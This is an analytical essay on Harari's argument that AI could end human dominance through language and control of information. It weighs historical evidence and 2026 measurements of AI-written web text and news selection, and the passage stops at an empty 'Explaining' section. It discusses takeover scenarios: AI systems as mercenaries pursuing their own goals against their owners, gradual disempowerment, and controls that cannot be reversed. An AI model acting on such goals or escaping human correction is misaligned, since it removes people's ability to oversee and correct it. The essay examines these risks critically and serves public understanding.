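# Could artificial intelligence end human dominance by controlling information?

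## What the claim says and which premises it needs

In an April 2023 essay for The Economist, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human dominance. *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* described this as "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." Harari reasoned that people use language to make laws, money, religions and governments, and that AI had learned to produce language. On his account, a system that became better at language than people are could take over from them by writing and talking, without weapons. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* called the argument more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare".

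### The claim from 2023 to 2026

The essay starts from things that exist only because people tell and believe stories about them, such as human rights and the value of banknotes. The printing press and radio spread stories that humans had made up, but AI can make up new ones. Harari expected it to imitate human stories at first and then move away from them, until people might find themselves "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

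Harari named several ways this could happen. People may argue about abortion or the war in Ukraine with AI accounts that they think are human. They gain nothing by trying to change a program's declared opinion, while the program can keep refining its messages to them. People may also grow attached to an AI. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job for saying publicly in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, but was struck that he had risked a well-paid job for a chatbot. Or people may come to rely on one AI adviser, an "oracle", for news, shopping and everything else. As remedies, Harari proposed safety checks before release, modelled on drug approval, and a legal duty for AI to disclose that it is AI.

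*Nexus*, Harari's history of information networks, followed in 2024. Its prologue traces human power to cooperation between large numbers of people, not to individuals. By then Harari was warning less about what AI writes and more about what it decides. Speaking to Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he gave the examples of AI deciding on loans at banks, jobs at companies and admissions at universities, and said that "AI bureaucrats" would be making the decisions. The 2023 essay repeatedly refers to "AI tools", but in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller about the new book, he wrote that AI "isn't a tool—it is an agent", meaning that it makes decisions itself, and called loss of control the main risk.

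At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, he applied the argument to law. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which can own property, file lawsuits and speak freely (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Corporations already have this status, but humans make their decisions, whereas an AI could make its own. He also predicted that most of the words in people's minds would soon come from a machine.

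In a London conversation with the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa on 5 October 2026, Harari emphasized a different argument. According to the extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that history and evolution offer no case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. He called for an end to the race to superintelligence, AI more intelligent than humans, but welcomed existing AI in medicine and transport. This argument depends on intelligence, so it would apply even to a machine that never produced a sentence. Harari also made the argument from language that evening ("Everything made of words will be taken over by AI"), and the two are easy to confuse. Only the language argument needs the five premises below.

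The dates he predicts have also moved closer. In 2023 he wrote of "the coming decades". In 2024 he compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and told Gardels to expect the AI equivalent of a T. rex in 2040 or 2050. In August 2026, *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported on a new interview with The Economist in which he thought it quite likely that within ten years, on current trends, AI would surpass humans intellectually and so take control.

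He has never called that outcome certain. The 2023 essay says there is still time to regulate. InternetUA reported that in the August interview he objected to talk of inevitability, which he said often comes from the heads of AI companies and relieves them of responsibility. The Nerve reported that he said in London, "Right now, we are still in control." So the claim is a conditional forecast that humans will lose control if AI development and deployment go on as they are, though they could still choose otherwise.

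### What the terms mean

**Human dominance** is the ability of humans, taken together, to decide the outcomes that matter to them and to reverse decisions they regret. Delegating decisions is compatible with dominance only if humans can take them back. For example, a city that lets software run its traffic lights has given up nothing important as long as the council can return to the old system. It has lost something once nobody remembers how the old system worked and the roads cannot function without the new one.

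"Taken together" refers to the species. Under a dictatorship most people decide very little, but humans still make the decisions. Harari made the same distinction in London when he said, "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human," which The Nerve used as its headline.

Here, a **non-human intelligence** is an AI system that solves problems and produces language. Harari often calls it "alien intelligence." Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes Harari's joke that the alien comes from California, not outer space. Harari told Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, that AI is alien because it makes decisions and invents ideas in a fundamentally different way from humans. Neither term implies that the system is conscious or has feelings.

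The systems that prompted the claim are **large language models**, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Each model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The bank raised its interest", a good model gives "rates" a high probability and "giraffes" almost none. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over an enormous number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and patterns of argument, because all of these help it predict text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers, people's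 ratings and tasks with checkable solutions.

The model answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text so far and repeating the step. When developers connect it to a browser, a mailbox or a bank account, its text can include commands that other software carries out. It can then work as an **agent**, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal and adjusts them to what happens.

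Some critics call AI's use of language glorified autocomplete. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Harari responded at Davos by asking his listeners whether they knew where the next word in their own minds came from. His argument does not depend on settling that question, because it concerns how the words affect the people who read them.

**Control of information** is the power to determine what gets written, what reaches people and how it is explained to them, in a way they cannot easily overrule.

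- **Writing** means producing the text. A shop owner asks a chatbot for a reply to an angry customer and sends it unchanged.
- **Selecting** means deciding which of the texts, pictures and videos in existence a person gets to see. Someone opens a video app on the bus and watches whatever comes first.
- **Explaining** means telling a person what something means. A tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot, asks whether the landlord may raise the rent, and reads the answer but never the lease.

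Machines have been selecting information for longer than they have done the other tasks, and language models do only part of the selecting. Most social media feeds run on ranking programs, which predict what a user will click on or keep watching. Harari counts these programs as AI and compares them to newspaper editors. In a recent talk, *The next 50 years*, he recalled that Lenin edited a newspaper before he ruled the Soviet Union, and that Mussolini went from editing one to ruling Italy. He said the most important editors today are algorithms and so have no names.

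The words "cannot easily overrule" distinguish control from help. If an AI drafts replies to a shop's complaints, it is only helping as long as the owner reads each draft and rewrites the bad ones. But if the shop receives four hundred complaints a day and the owner has dismissed the staff who used to answer them and no longer looks at the replies, the owner has handed over control of the correspondence, even though every letter is still legally the owner's.

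### Three claims that it resembles

In the 2023 essay, Harari mentions the familiar worry that AI spreads false news, with the 2024 American presidential race as the example, but he says that even such scenarios miss the big picture. False news does harm by being false, so fact-checking is at least a partial answer to it. Control of information could work with true statements alone. An adviser that knows ten relevant facts about a mortgage and mentions the same three to every customer hasn't lied, but it may still have determined what most of them will sign. Harari lays the basis for this point in the prologue of *Nexus*, where he attacks what he calls the naive view of information, on which more information leads to truth, and truth to both power and wisdom. If that view were right, a flood of machine-written text would do little lasting damage, because the truth would eventually prevail.

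Harari's argument from language does not require robots to seize power by force. He told Gardels that films such as *The Terminator* mislead people, who look around, see no robot rebellion and conclude that all is well. He compares AI to the best corporate tax lawyer in America, who is weaker than any lion when alone on the savannah but has more power than all the world's lions inside the American legal system, because he or she knows how to use it. Similarly, AI does not have to build an army if people install it in banks, courts and ministries that already have power. Harari does not rule out violence. In the prologue of *Nexus* he writes of AI that might "enslave or annihilate us", and he expects AI to choose targets in war.

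Harari's argument requires only that people respond to an AI as if it felt something. People also often take the claim to mean that AI is, or will become, conscious, but Harari wrote in 2023 that there was no indication of consciousness or feelings in AI. At Davos in 2026 he still saw "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Lemoine's case would support the argument equally well if LaMDA had no inner life.

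### The argument in five premises

Harari writes for a general public and has not set his argument out in steps. Reconstructed, it needs five premises.

1. Human dominance rests on cooperation through shared language and stories.
2. AI is taking over the writing, selecting and explaining of information.
3. Whoever controls information can steer decisions.
4. The resulting power would not simply belong to the humans who own the AI.
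5. People would not correct the change in time.

If all five premises hold, humans can no longer decide the outcomes that matter to them or reverse the decisions they regret, and human dominance ends without force.

Premise 1 is Harari's theory of history, which holds that humans rule the planet because believing the same stories lets millions of strangers work together. The argument needs a fairly strong version of this theory, in which language is not just one source of power among others such as weapons, factories and energy. Otherwise, an AI that mastered language would still face humans who held the rest. Harari defended the strong version at Davos by saying that engineers make weapons and soldiers carry them, but that to build an army somebody first has to use words to persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

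Premise 2 is a factual claim about what is happening now and where it is heading. It has three parts, one for each activity, and one part can be true while another is false. AI might select most of what people see while humans still write it, or AI might write a great deal that hardly anyone reads.

Premise 3 is much older than AI, and its "whoever" can be a priest, a party or a newspaper owner as well as a machine. In the conversation with Gardels, Harari illustrates it with the atomic bomb. Building one takes miners, builders and farmers as well as people who know physics, and a shared story has to bind them all to the project. He says this is why nuclear physicists in Iran take their orders from experts in Shiite theology, and why those in the Soviet Union took theirs from Communist ideologues. Steering is weaker than dictating, so the premise requires only that control of information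 shifts decisions reliably enough, across enough people, to determine the outcomes that matter.

Premise 4 makes the argument specific to AI. The first three premises would apply equally to a human press baron, whose power would not end human dominance. The argument therefore needs to explain why the companies and governments that own the machines would lose power over them. There are two quite different explanations, and Harari uses both.

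In one form of the premise, AI systems have goals of their own and use their position to pursue them. A story that Harari told at Davos, which he called part myth and part history, illustrates this form. In the story, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. Harari said that everyone understands that a mercenary has a mind of his own, but that leaders who want AI to fight their wars do not see that the same could be true of AI.

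The other form needs no such goals. Harari's example is the social media feed. The companies set their ranking programs to increase the time that users spend on the platform. Posts that stirred up hatred, fear and greed did this best, so the programs promoted them. Nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for outrage, he told Gardels, and a ranking program has no political aims. If one organisation after another across an economy and a state hands its decisions to AI, the same mechanism would lead to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence with no coordinated attempt to take power.

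The two versions need different evidence. The mercenary version depends on what goals AI systems have and whether they would act on them against their owners' wishes. The feed version depends on how markets, bureaucracies and elections behave once machines do most of the work, and it could come true even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to do. Since either version would satisfy premise 4, the premise is easier to satisfy than it first appears.

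The opposite is also a serious possibility, and Harari himself has warned of it. He told Edwards that a few countries might monopolise AI and dominate the others, as the first industrial powers did in the nineteenth century. At Davos he called AIs "immigrants" who would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. Both warnings describe a few people ruling through AI, which is a third kind of danger and would not end human dominance as defined here.

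Premise 5 is that people could not regain control. The claim needs this premise because societies later undo many of their bad decisions, so a temporary loss of control would not end human dominance. Harari gives two reasons why the loss might last. The first is that people might fail to notice or understand it. He compares them to horses, which can see one human hand another shiny coins for them but cannot grasp what money is. A financial system designed by AI might be just as opaque to every human at Davos. The second is that people might understand the loss but be unable to act. When Gardels asked whether companies could simply pull the plug, Harari asked in reply how you pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. A company can shut down one faulty model, but nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies because the AI inside them has turned out to be a mistake.

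The five premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If someone finds each premise 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. They also show how a conclusion can be more likely false than true and still be far too likely to ignore.

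The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If the first fails, AI could dominate culture while humans kept their power by other means. If the second or third fails, AI either never gains enough control over information or gains it but influences very little through it. If only the fourth fails, the power exists but some humans hold it. If only the fifth fails, humans lose control temporarily and then regain it.

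## Whether human dominance rests on shared stories

### Harari's theory of cooperation

In *Nexus*, Harari starts by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but in small groups, while ants cooperate in very large numbers but rigidly. Humans cooperate flexibly in very large numbers, and only humans have built empires, religions and trade networks. Personal acquaintance can't explain cooperation on this scale, because getting to know someone takes years and nobody can maintain close bonds with more than a few hundred people. A typical chimpanzee community has 20 to 60 members, and Neanderthal bands had a few dozen.

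Harari argues that about seventy thousand years ago, changes in the brain and in language enabled *Homo sapiens* to tell fictional stories and believe them. Networks had until then consisted of people who knew one another. After that, strangers could also cooperate if they knew the same story. Harari compares a story to a connector with unlimited outlets. The Bible, for example, connects the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, most of whom will never meet. Political leaders also connect people through stories, since almost none of their followers know them personally. Harari tells how Stalin scolded his son Vasily for exploiting the family name. "You're not Stalin and I'm not Stalin," he said, explaining that Stalin was the figure people saw in newspapers and portraits.

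Harari counts nations, money, laws and human rights as stories. sive.rs' *Sapiens*, a page of notes on his earlier book, quotes him as saying that these do not exist "outside the common imagination of human beings." Switzerland would cease to exist if everyone forgot about it, but the Matterhorn would still be there. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Makes Humans Different?*, Harari called money the one fiction that has become universal.

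Even on Harari's account, a large network needs people to keep lists and file documents as well as shared stories, so *Nexus* pairs mythology with bureaucracy. The Christian Church depended on the stories of the Bible, but the Bible existed only because church officials selected, edited and distributed the texts.

A network also needs truth and order. Harari told Gardels that a society which ignores reality completely will collapse, just as a bomb whose designers ignore physics will not explode. But he thinks order usually matters more. The truth takes effort to find and is often complicated and painful, whereas a fiction can be made simple and flattering. Fiction therefore has an advantage in holding people together, unless institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers do the work of finding out what is true. He concludes that for most of history, people who understood order have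 commanded people who "merely know the truth."

### Know-how and fiction

Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way skills and customs change as people pass them on, also explain human success by what people learn from each other, but they emphasise skills that work. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit survived there with layered caribou-skin clothing, snow houses that could reach 10 to 20 °C inside, stone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons for catching seals at their breathing holes. Boyd and his co-authors doubt that anyone, however clever, could work all this out alone.

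Their evidence includes the British expedition of Sir John Franklin, which got stuck in the ice off that same island in 1846 with a select crew and a three-year supply of food. Every man died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years and the main harbour's name means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his whole crew survived.

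An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The group did without these tools for about forty years and shrank, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the skills back and it grew again. Boyd and colleagues report that during those forty years the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks existed but no longer knew how to build them.

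A shared fiction works because people accept it, and a different fiction might have worked as well. Whether a kayak floats doesn't depend on what its owner believes, but know-how also depends on trust. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A cook who relied on taste would stop too early, so she is safe only if she follows a tradition that she cannot check and that tradition is right.

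*Trust and Cooperation* quotes Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation and similar means. That definition covers both a recipe for manioc and a creation myth. Cultural evolution therefore supports a broader version of premise 1, in which humans owe their dominance to shared information of every kind, and gives less support to Harari's emphasis on fiction.

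Researchers have also offered other explanations of how human networks grew. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer-controlled learners design virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large, only partly connected and able to learn from each other easily. The researchers suggest that a change in contact between groups could have set off modern human behaviour. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, point to hunter-gatherers' frequent moves between camps and their cooperation with people who are not relatives. Neither explanation requires that humans suddenly became able to believe in fictions. Harari's account is also harder to test, because a belief from seventy thousand years ago leaves only indirect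 traces.

### Weapons, land and labour

Cooperation may explain why humans rule over chimpanzees, but not which humans rule over others. A materialist would say that power among humans comes from coercion and from control of land, energy and machines. A peasant pays the landlord because the landlord has armed men, and the landlord can feed armed men because he has the land. On this view, the stories about noble blood come later and are not the source of his power.

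Historians' data lend this view some support. Its best-developed rival is the "Big Gods" hypothesis of the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues, which *Religion and Morality* explains. People can cheat unnoticed more easily among strangers in a city than in a village. According to the hypothesis, belief in a god who watches and punishes makes people behave even when no human is looking, so groups with such gods hold together and grow. *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Seshat, a large databank of past societies, and found that such beliefs did not drive the growth of complex societies. Warfare between groups, supported by the available resources, played a major role in the growth of both the beliefs and the societies, which would explain why moralizing gods and large states tend to occur together.

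*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) used the same databank to test 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found that how long a region had practiced agriculture and how far it was from the steppe predict where large societies arose in Africa, Europe and Asia.

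Whether human dominance rests on shared stories is still debated. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) cites studies that link belief in supernatural punishment to larger and more stratified societies, but notes that their data are incomplete and their samples unrepresentative. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* (2018) mentions evidence that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had become complex, perhaps in response. According to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (2020), other research links growth to information processing, since more people need more organisation, and no single factor can fully explain growth.

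These studies are evidence against one kind of story being the main cause of large states, but they do not test money, law or nationhood. They also do not cleanly separate material power from information, because iron weapons require smiths who have learned their trade and cavalry requires riders who follow orders.

Harari's reply about armies is that somebody must first persuade the soldiers. Soldiers can force peasants to obey, and other soldiers can force those soldiers, but he is right that the chain has to end with people who obey without a guard behind them. Those people may obey for pay or plunder, or because each expects the rest to obey, so they need to communicate but do not need a shared mythology.

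The argument from labour is more damaging to Harari, and his own example of the atom bomb illustrates it. He uses the example to show that the workers need a shared story, but it shows equally well that the government needs the workers. People whom a ruler needs have some power whatever they believe, because they can strike, desert or bargain. Stories are one way to get them to work, alongside wages and threats. If machines did the mining, farming and fighting, a ruler would not need to persuade people to do that work, and most people could lose their influence even if humans were still the best storytellers.

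### A failed currency and a conquered people

Money is Harari's best example of a shared story. You cannot eat a banknote, he told Edwards, but a stranger will give you bread for one as long as everybody believes the same story about it. "When people stop believing in the story, everything collapses." In Germany in 1923, the printing presses ran without pause and the notes became almost worthless, although their paper and ink were as good as before.

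People lost faith in the mark because the government was printing money far faster than the economy was producing goods, and shopkeepers could see prices rising from one day to the next. A better story about the mark would not have saved it. The farms and factories survived, and their owners fared much better than people with savings in the bank. Harari also mentions Bitcoin, whose price he says rises and falls with people's trust in its story. No tax office requires anyone to pay in Bitcoin, so it comes closer to a currency held up by belief alone, and its price is notoriously unstable.

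Conquered peoples are harder for him to explain. He said in the same interview that the first industrial powers conquered or dominated the whole world within decades. Under British rule, Indians kept their languages, epics and scriptures, but they no longer controlled the army, the treasury or foreign trade. If shared stories were enough for power, Indians should have kept power too.

Harari could say that the British had their own stories, about a crown, a nation and a trading company, and that these organised more people more effectively. That is a fair point, but when both sides have stories, something else can decide the outcome. In the interview he names steam engines and telegraphs, and only the telegraph carries information. Even in the tale of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries that he told in the Davos session, armed men seize a country by force rather than by telling a better story.

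### From words to control

Harari's critics often complain that he leaves out too much. The Week quotes the historian Daniel Immerwahr, who wrote in The Atlantic of Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications." Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, criticizes him for connecting the fall of the Roman Republic with inadequate information networks without mentioning thwarted land reform or political brinkmanship. The reviewer argues that the networks were too good for the republic's safety, because Julius Caesar could stay popular in Rome during his nine years away by sending home his *Commentaries* from Gaul.

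The example undermines Harari's explanation of Rome more than his general theory. Caesar's dispatches are good evidence that information helps people gain power. But he also came home with an army, and the *Commentaries* would hardly have made him dictator without it.

Other objections concern the word "fiction". Harari said in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post that as long as everybody believes in the same fiction, everybody obeys the same rules. Morris, in *Sapiens: Human Reality and Fiction*, found psychological insight in such a talk but also "overly simplistic and sloppy philosophy." Philosophy Now argues that the philosophical positions in *Sapiens* undercut Harari's later work.

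One difficulty is that "fiction" covers both false beliefs and conventions. A persuasive writer might talk someone out of the false belief that the king descends from the sun. But someone who accepts a ten-euro note correctly expects the baker to take it. Harari's comparison with football, in a book extract on Scroll.in, fits conventions better. Players know that people invented the rules, and they follow them because the other players and the referee do. An AI could write a clearer and fairer offside rule, but it wouldn't change any matches until a league adopted it.

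The same problem affects the central step of his Davos speech. Harari argued that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system, and that the same applies to books and religions. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* objects that he confuses the tool with its users, since ChatGPT produces text only when a person prompts it. The point about prompts is dated, because an AI agent can now work through a long task without a new prompt for each step. The more lasting difficulty is that writing a law well does not put it into force. A parliament has to pass it, judges apply it, police enforce it, and most people obey it without being forced. Harari knows that laws need enforcement, and Shortform's summary of his account in *Sapiens* lists coercion by armies, courts and police as one of two things that an imagined order requires.

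Harari also argued at Davos that Judaism gives people authority for learning the words in its books, and that an AI could remember all of them. But a congregation would still have to accept the AI as its teacher. The history of the Bible in *Nexus* suggests the same, since the officials who settled its contents had power because of their position in the Church, whether or not they wrote well. An AI could gain such a position. If members of parliament passed its drafts unread and judges copied out its reasoning, it would greatly influence the law even if its prose were mediocre. Harari's later warning about AI bureaucrats is therefore stronger than his slogan about everything made of words.

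### Necessary but not sufficient

Premise 1 is sound if it means that large-scale human power needs shared information. Armies need orders, money needs common expectations, and crafts need teachers. The evidence does not support the stronger reading that whoever controls language controls everything else, since conquered peoples had plenty of language too.

Even on the weaker reading, an AI that controlled a country's communications could keep its generals, farmers and engineers from acting together. They would still have all the tanks, land and machines, but they can use these on a large scale only by communicating, so holding every other source of power would not by itself keep humans safe. To rule the country rather than paralyse it, however, the AI would need people or machines to grow the food, run the power stations and enforce the orders as it directed.

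## How much of what people read AI now writes, selects and explains

Premise 2 is about control, but most measurements show only that information passes through AI, as when a chatbot corrects a web page's grammar. Researchers can count pages and users, but they can't tell from a finished page who decided what it would say.

### Writing

The newest estimate for the web, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that AI had written or edited the text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

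Nobody can check millions of pages by hand, so these figures depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI text. Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. The researchers measured false alarms by running their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. They measured misses by running it on collections of known AI text, where it caught about 72% of the English texts but only 36% of those in other languages.

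These two rates make it possible to correct a raw count. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, the detector flags a share *f* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*) of all pages, so *p* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). With *e* at 4.5% and *s* at 72%, if the detector flagged 27% of pages, the true share would be about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text, and a second detector for English pages.

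*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used the same archive and main detector as Visokay and colleagues but got a much lower number. It found signs of AI on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% of English-only pages for August. Pew did not correct for missed AI text, but that alone can't explain a threefold difference, since a detector that catches 72% of AI pages would turn a true 14% into 10%. The two teams probably also set different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written. On pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged around 1% at Pew's setting and 4.5% at the other team's. The other team's setting would also catch more pages that AI had only edited, so the estimated share depends partly on how much editing counts as writing.

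The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram's commercial detector to test English websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, the detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Visokay and colleagues also cite a Graphite analysis in which AI's share of new English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. If Graphite is right, AI's share of the whole web could keep growing for a while as new pages replace old ones, even though people still write much of what is new.

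Much of this text is on sites that few people are likely to visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The top group has about 900 sites, including WordPress, Yahoo, Harvard and the Financial Times. AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages in that group, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, account for almost four-fifths of the growth. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but an estimate weighted by what people read would probably be below 24%.

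Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram's commercial detector, which labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. An outside test had put the detector's false positive rate at 0.08%, which would mean that about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were flagged wrongly. The flagged share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was highest for weather reports and well below average for articles on war and crime. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

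Word frequencies can be used to estimate AI use in scientific papers without a detector. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in some 15 million abstracts and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency predicted from earlier years. Words such as "delves" had suddenly become far more common. From this excess they calculated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum, because AI can edit an abstract without using any of these words, and it is now two years old. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, compared word frequencies in peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's papers. They estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and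 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences.

These methods work better for large collections than for single texts. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

The percentages so far show only that text passed through AI, not that AI decided what it argued. Russell and colleagues also looked at opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, where the detector flagged 4.5%, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Some of the flagged pieces were published under the names of senators, governors and chief executives. A senator who asks a chatbot to turn her position on tariffs into 800 words still controls the argument. If she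 asks it what her position should be, she gives up some of that control, but the detector would flag both articles.

The content of the texts is better evidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar websites were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs of AI sites scored 0.070 on average and pairs of other sites 0.053, so the AI sites were a third more alike, though still very different from one another. AI text was also about twice as positive in tone. The people who published these sites presumably did not set out to sound alike or cheerful, so both traits seem to come at least partly from the models. The researchers found no significant decline in factual accuracy as AI text spread, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more false information.

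AI may also be changing how people talk. Pew found that words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled on recent web pages after early 2023, but AI wrote some of those pages, so this does not show that people's own language has changed. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) transcribed hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in speech after its release. Some speakers may have been reading out scripts that AI had written, though this is less likely in podcast conversations. The study shows that people pick up vocabulary from AI, directly or from each other, but it does not show that they pick up opinions.

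### Selecting

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report* (2026), and reported that social media and video networks have become the most widely used way of getting news. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of respondents used these networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organisations' own websites and apps.

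On most of these networks, programs rank the posts, so software now helps select the news for about half of the people surveyed. But the 54% measures where people go for news, not how much the ranking changes what they see. Someone who follows three newspapers on Facebook may see much the same stories as on the papers' websites, or may see only the ones that made other readers angry. To measure control, researchers would have to compare what people see with what they would have seen under a different ranking or none.

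Search engines used to select pages and leave the reading to the user. Google's AI Overviews, short written answers above the search results, also summarise what the pages say. By March 2026 Google offered them in every market in the Reuters Institute's survey except France. Google switches them off for certain news queries, especially about breaking news, and shows links to original reporting instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Someone who searches for background to the same event can still get an AI Overview. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a separate survey of nine countries, in which 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week.

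A summary has more influence over which information reaches readers when they don't open its sources. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original story. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Roughly four in nine of those users click through regularly, if their own accounts are accurate. The others mostly depend on the information in the chatbot's answer.

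*AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two descriptions language models would choose when one was written by a human and the other by a language model. The descriptions covered consumer products, academic papers and films, and the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several that anyone can download. The researchers borrowed the design from job discrimination studies, in which employers receive applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name. Because models often favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

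The models consistently preferred options described by a language model. The effect was largest for products, where GPT-4 chose the AI-written descriptions about 89% of the time and human raters chose them only about 36% of the time. So the AI text was not simply better, at least by human taste. The gap was smaller for papers and films because people also leaned towards the AI version.

This experiment comes closer to evidence of control than any count of AI-written pages, because the preference came from the models and changed which option was chosen. If shops, employers and journals let such models do the first round of screening, people who write for themselves will be at a disadvantage and will have a reason to let an AI rewrite their text. AI's role in selecting would then increase its share of writing. But the experiment used models that are now several generations old and a small group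 of research assistants as human raters, and the choices had no consequences for anyone. It also didn't measure how often companies leave such choices to a model without checking them.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index that would come closer to measuring control. One part would measure the share of widely consumed works that humans mainly created, weighted by how much attention each receives, so a rabbit breeder's website would matter much less than a front page or a popular video. Another would measure the share of decisions about distribution that humans make. The paper doesn't calculate the index for any country. Doing so would require data on what people watch and read, and platforms hold much of that data.

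### Explaining

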